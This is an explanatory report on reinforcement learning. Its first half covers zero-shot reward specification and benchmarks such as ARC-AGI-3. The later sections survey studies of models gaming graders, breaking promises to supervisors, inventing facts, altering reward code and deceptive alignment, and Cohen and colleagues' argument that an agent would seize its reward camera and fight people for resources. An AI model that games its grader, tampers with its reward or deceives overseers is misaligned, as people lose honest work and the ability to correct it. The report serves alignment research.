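
### A reward function or a few scored states

In a zero-shot test, an agent can't learn the new reward by trial and error. *Successor features* let it calculate how well a policy would do under a new reward without running the policy again. The method describes each state s with a few numbers, called *features* and written φ(s), and assumes that the reward is approximately a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·z, where z is the vector of weights.

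Suppose a cleaning robot has two features, the dust it collects at each step and the energy it uses. The user scores three examples instead of writing down a formula.

| Dust | Energy | User's score | Score from z = (2.1, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

No pair of weights fits all three scores exactly. Regression finds the weights with the smallest total squared error, which are 2.1 for dust and −0.9 for energy. Each prediction is then off by 0.1.

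During pre-training, the robot learned the discounted total of each feature that each of its policies produces. These totals are the policy's successor features:

ψ = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The weights z are the same at every step, so we can factor them out of the sum. The policy's value is therefore ψ·z, and a new reward changes only z.

| Policy | Total dust | Total energy | Value if z = (2.1, −0.9) | Value if z = (2.1, −0.3) |
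|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep fast | 10 | 12 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| Sweep slowly | 7 | 4 | 11.1 | 13.5 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sweeping slowly is best with the user's scores. If electricity becomes cheaper and the weight on energy falls to −0.3, sweeping fast is best, and the robot can calculate this with a few multiplications.

At each step, the robot can choose the action that has the highest value if one of its stored policies takes over afterwards. This can work better than following one policy for the whole run. Di Ventura and colleagues describe a further refinement, *universal successor features*, which replaces the stored policies with a single network that takes z as an input. Pre-training teaches the network to act well for many random values of z. When the tester reveals a reward, the agent calculates z by regression and runs the policy the network gives for it.

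This can go wrong in three ways. If no feature represents the cat, no choice of z can specify that the robot should avoid it. If the agent has only a few stored policies, none of them may suit the new reward. And the learned totals may be inaccurate, particularly for behaviour that was rare in pre-training. Di Ventura and colleagues compared several methods in a small grid of four rooms with 104 states, where they could calculate each kind of error exactly. The methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in where those errors came from.

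Regression can also pick a poor z when a better one exists. Asadulaev and colleagues demonstrate this with a point moving around a ring, in recordings that mostly cover the inner part. A user assigns rewards to the recorded states, for example high rewards in the shape of a cross. Ordinary regression gives every recorded state equal weight, so it fits the crowded inner region well but blurs the rest of the cross. ZOL instead estimates which states the policy for each candidate z would visit and gives those states more weight. It then adjusts z to raise the estimated return, and recovers the shape much more clearly.

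Another test of ZOL used 16 simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run or moving a point to a corner of a maze. The agents had trained on recordings of exploration without any of the test rewards. ZOL builds on a method called forward-backward representations, which learns how much time each policy will spend in each state instead of starting from a fixed list of features. ZOL's average return was 627.2, compared with 592.5 for the underlying method and 616.9 for a competing method that was allowed to practise in the environment after receiving the goal.

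ZOL's results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. It raised the return from 165 to 225 on finding the maze's bottom right corner, but only from 454 to 456 on running with the walker. ZOL scored 411 on making a four-legged robot walk, while another method scored 600. ZOL keeps its network's parameters fixed but searches for z after it receives the reward, so it is not zero-shot in the strictest sense that Di Ventura and colleagues propose.

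### An instruction in words

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent built on the language model Gemini. It plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in games left out of its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and reported that it completed more tasks in them than its predecessor.

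In this kind of test, the game is newer to the agent than the goal is. An instruction to chop down a tree may be new in ASKA, but a language model's training text includes a lot about trees and axes, and many games involve chopping wood. Success shows that the agent can connect familiar words with an unfamiliar screen, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence about how the agent would handle goals unlike any it has met.

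Instructions also make success harder to measure. A program can check whether a robot is on a particular square, but a person or another model has to judge whether it has followed an instruction like "find somewhere sheltered", so the agent's score depends partly on the judge.

### Time to practise

A zero-shot agent has no reason to learn how to find out what its goal is. Ollivier proves that if several rewards share the same z, the best policy for that z is optimal for their average. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in one corner of a room and, given z, the left and right corners are equally likely to be the rewarded one. The average reward is 0.5 per step in each corner, so the best policy goes to the nearer corner and stays there, even if the reward is in the other one. An agent that could respond to its rewards would move to the other corner after receiving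 none.

Such an agent needs more than one attempt and a memory of what happened before. DeepMind's work on this began with XLand (2021), a vast collection of video-game-like tasks. DeepMind's later agent, AdA (2023), learned to improve over several attempts at a new task without changing its parameters, by using what had happened so far in the task as part of its input. This is called *in-context learning*. AdA's designers supplied the generator of its training tasks, and the agent received information about each task's goal and rules.

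In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) instead has the agent practise on goals that the training system finds automatically. The method, ULEE, groups several attempts at the same goal into a *lifetime* and trains the policy to maximise the discounted reward over the whole lifetime. The policy receives its earlier observations, actions and rewards, but no description of the goal.

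Training an agent on whole lifetimes rewards it for gathering information. Suppose a reward of 1 is always behind the same one of two doors, and the agent can open only one door per attempt. Always choosing the left door earns an average total of 5 over ten attempts. Trying the left door once, and switching if it is wrong, earns an average of 0.5 on the first attempt and 1 on each of the other nine, or 9.5 in total. If training counted only the first attempt, it would not favour either strategy.

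Practice goals have to be neither trivial nor impossible. In ULEE, a separate policy searches the environment for states that the agent will struggle to reach, and another network predicts how often the agent would fail at each one. Training uses goals with a predicted failure rate between 10 and 90 per cent. ULEE measures failure over the last attempts in a lifetime, so a goal that the agent misses at first but reliably reaches later counts as easy. Chang and colleagues similarly discarded problems that their language model always failed or nearly always solved.

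Pappalardo tested the method in small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where the agent saw only a 5-by-5 patch of squares. Each of two collections contained a million combinations of goals, rules and objects, and Pappalardo reserved 100,000 of these for testing. In the harder collection, the agent had to trigger up to two rules, for instance by bringing certain objects together, before the goal became possible.

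Across 20 attempts, the pre-trained agent reached more than twice as many held-out goals as either an agent acting at random or one pre-trained with an older method that teaches a set of distinct skills. By the thirtieth attempt, its average return had as much as tripled. But on two of the three benchmarks, it earned no reward on 60 per cent of the tasks, even after practice. An average over goals can therefore rise substantially while the agent still fails at most of them.

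*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) also gives the agent time to practise, but shows it the target from the start. In its 51 tasks, a simulated robot arm has to arrange blocks into a given structure, and may experiment over several attempts before it succeeds. Knowing where each block should end up is often not enough to work out how to get it there.

In one task, the target is a T, with two blocks side by side on top of a single block. The top blocks fall off if they are placed in the obvious way. Turning the bottom block by about 45 degrees solves this, because the diagonal of its upper face is longer than its side and supports both blocks. Another target is a leaning tower, for which the robot must build temporary scaffolding, add counterweights and then remove the scaffolding.

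In a 2026 version of the paper, Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each at its highest level of reasoning. The models received text descriptions of the scene and could give high-level commands such as picking up a block and placing it. Each model had a single attempt in one set-up and three in the other, where it also wrote summaries of its mistakes and plans to use in later attempts.

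With three attempts, the agents averaged over 90 per cent success on the 23 easy tasks, most of which need only a simple series of placements. On the 27 hard tasks, the best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, solved two, and nearly all the others solved none. In the T task, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to place a block where it would fall. It concluded that the structure couldn't stand without support and ended up holding one of the top blocks in place.

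Ghugare and colleagues say the main weakness was a lack of exploration, since the agents rarely tried something just to see what would happen. Their evidence supports this for the T task, where the agent kept returning to the obvious plan. The cause of failure is less clear on the other tasks, because the agents also made poor plans and rarely used fine movements such as nudging a block. Because of cost, the researchers ran each agent only once per task, and newer models have since replaced all three they tested.

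Every algorithm used to train agents from scratch, without language, on tasks with up to four blocks fell to zero success as the number of blocks and the complexity of the structures rose. Pre-training on human text therefore gave the language models a large advantage on easy tasks, but it didn't supply the discoveries that hard tasks require.

### No stated goal

All of these tests give the agent either a description of the goal or a reward that it can use to find the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 short games, gives it neither. The games use a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. At each turn, the agent sees the grid and presses a key, undoes its last move or selects a square. The instructions tell the agent that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but they don't explain what counts as winning or what any of the actions do.

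An agent has to experiment to find out how the game works, guess which situation ends the level, and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic notions about objects, space, physics and other agents. They considered two games too similar if one short program could solve both.

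The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private. It also made them different in kind from the public games, because its previous benchmarks had shown that secrecy alone doesn't keep a test unfamiliar. In those benchmarks, a model had to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, with each colour represented by a number. The foundation found that Gemini 3 used the correct colours for these numbers, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the colours. It concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. If a developer trains a model on millions of puzzles generated to resemble the private ones, the private puzzles no longer show much about how the model handles unfamiliar tasks.

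### Scoring by the number of actions

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and their results supplied a baseline h for each level, roughly the count of a good but not exceptional player. If the agent finishes the level in a actions, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1 per cent. To save money, the foundation stops the agent once it has used five times the human count.

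Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the third, which scores 0.25, and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25 per cent. The final score is the average over all games.

A game qualified if at least two of the ten people finished every level the first time they encountered the game. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that each game is solvable without special training, not that a typical person would solve them all. The baseline for each level also comes only from people who finished that level.

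Only actions in the game count towards the score, so an agent can think for hours between moves without lowering it. The foundation's leaderboard shows the cost of each run separately. This rule makes sense for measuring how much an agent learns from each move, but it measures general efficiency less completely, since a person also has limited time.

### From under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1 per cent. The foundation published later results in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

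| Date | System | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT 5.4 | 0.20 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9 |

The March scores are very low even for an agent that gets no further than the opening level, which the designers deliberately made easy. An agent that finished only that level in every game, as efficiently as the human baseline, would score 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent. If it took five times as many actions as the baseline, it would score about 0.27 per cent.

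The score of 62.7 per cent doesn't show on its own whether an agent is a little slow everywhere or fails at the hardest levels. Because of the squaring, an agent would get that score by finishing every level of every game with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline. It would score slightly more, 66.7 per cent, by matching the baseline on the first four levels and never finishing the fifth.

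A *harness* is the software around a model that determines such things as what the model receives at each turn and which tools it can use. The foundation considers its standard harness the fair way to compare companies. The 99.9 per cent result came on the same day from a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps from earlier turns. The 37-point gap therefore comes from the difference in set-up, not from improvement over time.

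A harness can greatly raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes earlier experiments in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. On one version of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent with such a harness. On another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without one. The model could evidently read the grid and choose valid actions, but the harness provided a strategy that suited only some games.

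Whether the agent's score is 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the agent includes everything that helps turn observations into actions, then a harness that organises the model's memory is part of it, and 99.9 per cent is a real result for the whole system. But if people wrote the harness with the benchmark in mind, part of the score reflects their knowledge of the games. A good check is to run the same harness, unchanged, on tasks it was not designed for.

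The rise on the standard harness is harder to dismiss, because the test games stayed private and later models had the same kind of access to them as earlier ones. But it doesn't prove equally large gains in unfamiliar situations, because the format became public in March and a developer can train a model on large numbers of imitation games. The foundation tries to discount such preparation but can't see all of a company's training data.

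### Is this still reward maximisation?

If the distribution of goals is known, an agent tested on many goals can still be described as maximising one reward, because pre-training and testing combine into a single larger optimisation problem. Minimising the zero-shot loss is the same as maximising the expected return in an environment that draws a goal at the start of each run, passes z to the agent and gives the reward for that goal. Ollivier uses this by calculating how the loss changes with the features for several distributions of rewards, so that training can reduce the loss directly. ULEE's lifetimes fit the same description, with the return counted over many attempts.

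Nobody knows the distribution of a general agent's future goals, so the designer has to choose one for pre-training. Even methods that seem neutral assume a distribution. Ollivier shows that the usual method, which fits z by regression and runs the best policy for φ(s)·z, is optimal on average if the reward in each state is independent of the rewards in all other states. Household goals don't meet this condition, because if one square of a wet floor carries a penalty, the squares next to it probably do too.

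Ollivier suggests several alternatives, including rewards that vary smoothly, single target states, and a few scattered targets with random weights. Training can mix them by switching between them at random, because the loss for a mixture is the average of the separate losses. A wider mixture is more likely to include the kind of goal the agent faces later, but someone still has to choose the proportions.

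In Pappalardo's experiments, the agent finds its own practice goals, but the designer decides what counts as a goal. The results show how much that choice can matter. In one version, a goal was a certain number of each type of object on the grid. In another, it was an exact arrangement of the grid together with the agent's position. The table gives the average return on other grid puzzles after 20 attempts.

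| Puzzle | Acting at random | Trained on object counts | Trained on exact arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross an empty 16-by-16 room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Reach a locked room | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Counting objects prepared the agent well for puzzles about doors and objects, while practising exact arrangements seems to have prepared it better for moving to a particular place. The latter comparison is uncertain because the figures for the empty room varied widely across the four training runs. The difference on the first two puzzles is too large to dismiss for that reason. Neither version prepared the agent for the locked room.

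ARC-AGI-3 has a reward of a sort, since its designers set a winning condition for every level and each extra action lowers the score. An observer who knows these rules can describe the best player as maximising the expected score over such games, with the winning condition as a hidden part of the state. That description is accurate but doesn't explain how the player works out from a few moves what counts as a win.

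The benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* measures how well an agent infers a goal that someone else has set. The paper presents the test as one of "goal-setting", which it describes as finding desirable future states without explicit instructions, but the designers decided in advance which states would count. An agent that ignored the exit and skilfully arranged the coloured squares into a pattern of its own choosing would score nothing.

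## Does a trained system pursue the reward it was trained on?

Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep a house clean and gives it a reward of 1 for every piece of dirt it picks up. In the training house, all the dirt happens to lie on dark tiles. A chip in the robot counts the rewards. The trained robot could fail to do what its designer wants in three ways. It could tip its bin onto the floor and pick up the same dirt again. It could patrol the dark tiles of a new house and leave crumbs on a pale carpet. Or it could ignore the dirt and alter the chip's count.

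Tipping out the bin is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the task as written in a way its designer did not intend. Patrolling the dark tiles is *goal misgeneralisation*, which means competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Altering the count is *reward-signal seeking*, which means choosing actions for the sake of the reward number itself, even when they harm performance on the task.

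These failures need different remedies. If the reward were for having a clean floor at the end of the day, the robot would have no reason to tip out the bin. That reward would not stop it from following dark tiles, so the designer would also need to train it in houses with dirt on pale floors. A robot that pursues the count may alter it as soon as it can, in any house and under any reward.

### Scoring well on a badly written task

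When language models are trained, the reward is often the output of a reward model, which can give high scores to bad answers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rising score reflects better answers. They trained models from three families against imperfect reward models and used separate "gold" reward models as a proxy for true quality. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in reward did not reflect better quality, and the gold score levelled off.

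The bad habits depended on what each reward model rewarded. Neither of the two imperfect reward models checked facts. One gave high scores to confident, specific answers, and in 97 to 100 per cent of test questions the models trained on it invented details about things that don't exist. The other gave high scores to displays of diligence, and the models trained on it deflected 67 to 98 per cent of factual questions. This is good evidence that the models learned to satisfy the reward as written, although the gold score is only a model's estimate of quality.

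Larger systems also game their tests. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites this evaluation and also examines versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training. On tasks designed to reveal an interest in grading, these versions looked for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. That figure does not estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use.

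A reward that is almost right can also lead to very bad behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that mistakes her means for her end would just cook more vegetables.

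The main example has three states: a waiting state, the means and the end. The agent starts in the waiting state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to the means, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the end, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the waiting state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly sets the reward for the means to 5 instead of −1.

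| What the agent does | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going round to the end | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the means | −1 | 5 |
| Stays in the waiting state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the mistaken reward stays at the means forever and gets the lowest possible true reward. Staying there would be the best policy even if the reward at the means were only 1, a hundredth of the reward at the end. The reward shaping described earlier avoids this problem because moving back subtracts as much reward as moving forward adds. Here the agent collects the extra reward at every step without making any more progress.

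Learning a reward from people's choices can produce the same mistake. Suppose a person compares two short clips of a game, one ending with the agent beside a key and the other with the agent facing a wall. The person prefers the first clip because the key will be useful later, but the usual method assumes that the preference reflects only rewards within the clips. The method therefore learns a reward for being near keys.

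Marklund and colleagues prove a strong version of this. They assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in. If each comparison is between single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so collecting more comparisons of this kind would not help.

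The same thing seems to have happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, and its learned reward was high when it climbed. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would bring no more reward, so the therapist might keep prompting one-minute successes and never attempt longer ones.

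The mistake is dangerous when the agent can't return often to the states people really value and can easily remain in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. However, the theorem about slight mistakes covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing means with ends to be too strict for real settings.

### Learning a goal that came with the reward

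Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. The best-known example is an agent from 2022 that played the video game CoinRun. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and that it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals earned the same reward during training.

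The coin example shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how to predict which goal it will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 at every other step. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and the other 96 trained on two goals in sequence.

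Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, with one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. This gave 276 test environments, and each agent played 100 mazes in each.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though their training had not required them to choose between objects in this way. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess player's rating, and assumed that an agent's probability of choosing one object over another depended on the difference in scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

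The features of the training goals strongly influenced these preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. After training on the second goal, agents also kept some of the preferences they had learned from the first. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

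Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises its score to a fixed level L. In a simplified version where features do not influence one another, the value of feature i rises by

(L − v) × sᵢ² / Σs²

where v is the goal's score before training, sᵢ is how strongly the feature stands out to the network, and the sum covers the goal's features.

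Suppose L is 5, colours have a strength of 1, shapes have a strength of 2, and all values start at 0. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| Feature | Value after the red cross | Value after the red ring too | Value after the red ring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |

After both stages, a red ring scores 5 and a red cross scores 5.8. The agent would therefore choose the red cross 69 per cent of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded it only for reaching red rings. The ring shape is worth less than it would have been without the first stage, because red already supplied part of the score.

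These numbers are invented, but the full model predicted real agents well. It used 57 settings to describe 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

A version of the model that considered only the last goal did worse, so an agent's earlier training matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model. So in these experiments, the best guide to a learned goal was the set of features that accompanied reward at any stage, weighted by how much they stood out. All the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, and each training sequence was run only once. The preference for shape in particular may not carry over to other networks.

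### Networks that plan

The agents in these mazes may follow learned responses without planning. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered what would happen if training produced a network that itself searches for good actions. They called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, and this report calls it a learned optimiser.

Such a network might arise because tasks vary. A robot trained in a handful of mazes can memorise the turns, but no network can store the turns for every possible maze. A network that works out each route on the spot needs to store only a method. Training would then favour the method and whatever objective it searches for, provided that objective earns high reward in the training mazes. A planner that aims for green lamps would earn as much reward there as one that aims for docks. In an unfamiliar house,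 it would also be more likely than a network that had memorised turns to reach a green lamp that isn't at a dock.

A planner that has a goal of its own and expects training to change that goal may behave as its designers wish until training is over. Hubinger and colleagues called this *deceptive alignment*. It requires much more than planning, since the network must also have a lasting goal and know that it is in training.

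There is now direct evidence that trained networks can plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in search procedure, but they could read from its internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, and they could change its route by altering that activity. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. When they suppressed the chosen word inside the network, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

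Both cases show a network representing a future result and choosing steps that lead to it. Neither shows that the network pursues one objective across many situations, which the worry about deceptive alignment requires.

### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably pursue the reward it was trained on. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

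Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that it is the number in front of the camera. The agent can test them by holding a card that reads "1" in front of the lens. Suppose it normally earns 0.6 per step, expects 1,000 more steps, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent. It loses at most one step's reward by running the experiment. If the camera hypothesis is right, it gains an extra 0.4 on each of the other 999 steps, so the expected gain is about 40.

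Once the card works, the agent's remaining risk is that someone will take the card away. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that the agent would then have reason to use ever more resources to protect the camera, competing with people who need those resources.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must plan for future reward, form hypotheses at least as well as a person, and recognise when an experiment is worth the reward it gives up. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis about the box. The experiment must give up little reward, and the agent must have some action available that lets it interfere and be able to defeat people who try to stop it. A chess program that can only output moves fails several of these conditions. For trained networks, the most important assumption is that the agent plans for future reward.

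### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training does not normally produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task when it can't have both. The cleaning robot would be a reward optimiser if it reliably preferred altering its count to picking up dirt.

His main argument is that when the robot picks up dirt and receives a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising dirt and moving the arm. If no computation about the count contributed to the action, training has none to strengthen. Therefore, a robot that later learns about the count will not automatically have a reason to increase it.

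Some theorems guarantee that a learner finds the policy with the highest reward, but they typically assume that it tries every action often enough. Turner points out that a real-world robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He argues by analogy that if learning always led to the greatest reward, even people who had never tried cocaine would travel across the world to take it.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily make them pursue reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent receives reward only at its goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making this their main aim.

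He also argues that an agent with a goal other than reward has a reason not to tamper with the reward. A robot whose goal is clean floors can predict that altering its count would reinforce the habit of altering it and leave the floors dirty.

Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. He accepts that an agent built explicitly to plan for reward would seize control of the reward, but doubts that real training produces anything close to such an agent. He therefore disagrees with Cohen, Hutter and Osborne mainly about which agents training produces.

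### What Turner changed

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began to seek it early in reinforcement learning, before it had a concept of reward. This may be true of a robot that starts with random parameters. But a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, training and AI systems that pursue high scores, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-related computations from the start.

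He has two other reasons for now considering reward-signal seeking more likely than he did in 2022. A model may learn from its training text that clever AI systems pursue reward, and then behave like one. It has also proved easier than he expected to give a language model a chosen priority, which could be reward.

He still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's target, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal. He does not think ordinary cheating on tests contradicts the last claim. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass, which is specification gaming. People often use "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and tampering with the reward, so evidence of one can be mistaken for evidence of the other.

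Turner has made two predictions that published results could refute. The first is about whether standard reinforcement learning will produce a system that tries to influence its reward signal and, across varied tasks, chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70 per cent of the time. The second adds that this behaviour must come from reinforcement learning and not from stereotypes about AI. Researchers could show this by, for example, reproducing the behaviour in a model whose training text did not mention AI. He expects reinforcement learning will not produce such a system spontaneously.

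One experiment he cites is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues trained a language model on increasingly serious forms of specification gaming, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model altered this code in well under 1 per cent of roughly 33,000 trials, which fits Turner's view that such systems rarely pursue the reward signal. But a comparison model without this training never altered the code, so the experiment also shows that training on milder kinds of gaming can occasionally lead to tampering.

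### Does training favour whatever gets itself selected?

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim, namely that a trained policy does not necessarily act to maximise reward. It adds that researchers look for methods that achieve high reward across many tasks. Their choice of methods also shapes trained systems, so evidence from today's weaker methods may not apply to later ones.

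The essay also describes a person whom aliens train to predict alien text. After each wrong answer, surgeons alter the person's brain. The person doesn't care about the score but has a good reason to raise it, perhaps by reading an answer card that the aliens left in view. A commenter objects that the person had goals before the training began, unlike a new network. The objection is fair for a network with random parameters but weaker for a language model, which may have picked up goals from human text.

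The AI-safety organisation Redwood Research judges whether training favours any given motive by asking whether a system with that motive would cause training to select it. For example, a system that wants as many paper clips as possible in the distant future may do well in training in order to gain more influence later. Training would then favour this motive even though it has nothing to do with reward.

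The answer can depend on how a system pursues its goal. Suppose a system's goal is a high reward number in its log files. If it changes the logs but not the reward that the learning algorithm uses, training will not reinforce the change. The same is true of the cleaning robot if the chip only displays a copy of the count.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who take reward-seeking seriously should also consider similar motives, some of which are at least as plausible. A classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode, but a system could instead aim to be selected by training. These motives can produce the same behaviour for a long time, then different behaviour once the system is in use.

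This reply and Turner's argument are more compatible than they appear. If many motives earn the same reward, reward alone cannot determine which of them training produces. Turner's argument therefore does not rule out that a system will seek reward, but selection does not prove that it will. One reason to expect reward-seeking is that it works on many tasks. Recognising dirt helps a robot to clean, whereas working out what the grader wants can help a language model with mathematics, programming and conversation. Turner acknowledged this possibility in his original essay, but noted that broad training also favours doing the rewarded tasks.

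### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tells the truth may do so because its developers want honesty or because it expects the grader to score honesty highly. Both explanations predict the same behaviour whenever the developers and the grader agree. To test which explanation was right, Højmark and colleagues made the model believe that the developers and the grader disagreed.

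They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers about what OpenAI's grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They then trained one copy of a model to predict this text. A second copy received documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If R is the share of answers with a particular feature, the measurement is

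R(grader favours it, leadership opposes it) − R(leadership favours it, grader opposes it)

Suppose the feature is single quotation marks in code. If the first copy uses them 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that followed its leadership would have a negative gap. The documents need to describe conflicting preferences because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

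Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average over 14 coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Gaps between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming problems but less certain on some longer ones.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in per cent.

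| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. The belief that honesty would earn reward made it honest, even though its documents also described a leadership that wanted it to finish the task at any cost. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

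The method also distinguished models that had learned to cheat on programming tests while being trained by Redwood Research. After this training, the average gap on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the cheating, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to follow the grader.

These results are the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes will earn reward. They do not refute Turner's prediction, because a model that changes its quotation marks is still doing the task, and breaking a promise to finish code is not reward tampering. One late version of o3 did ignore a user's request for an odd number because the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, but Højmark and colleagues picked that example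 by hand.

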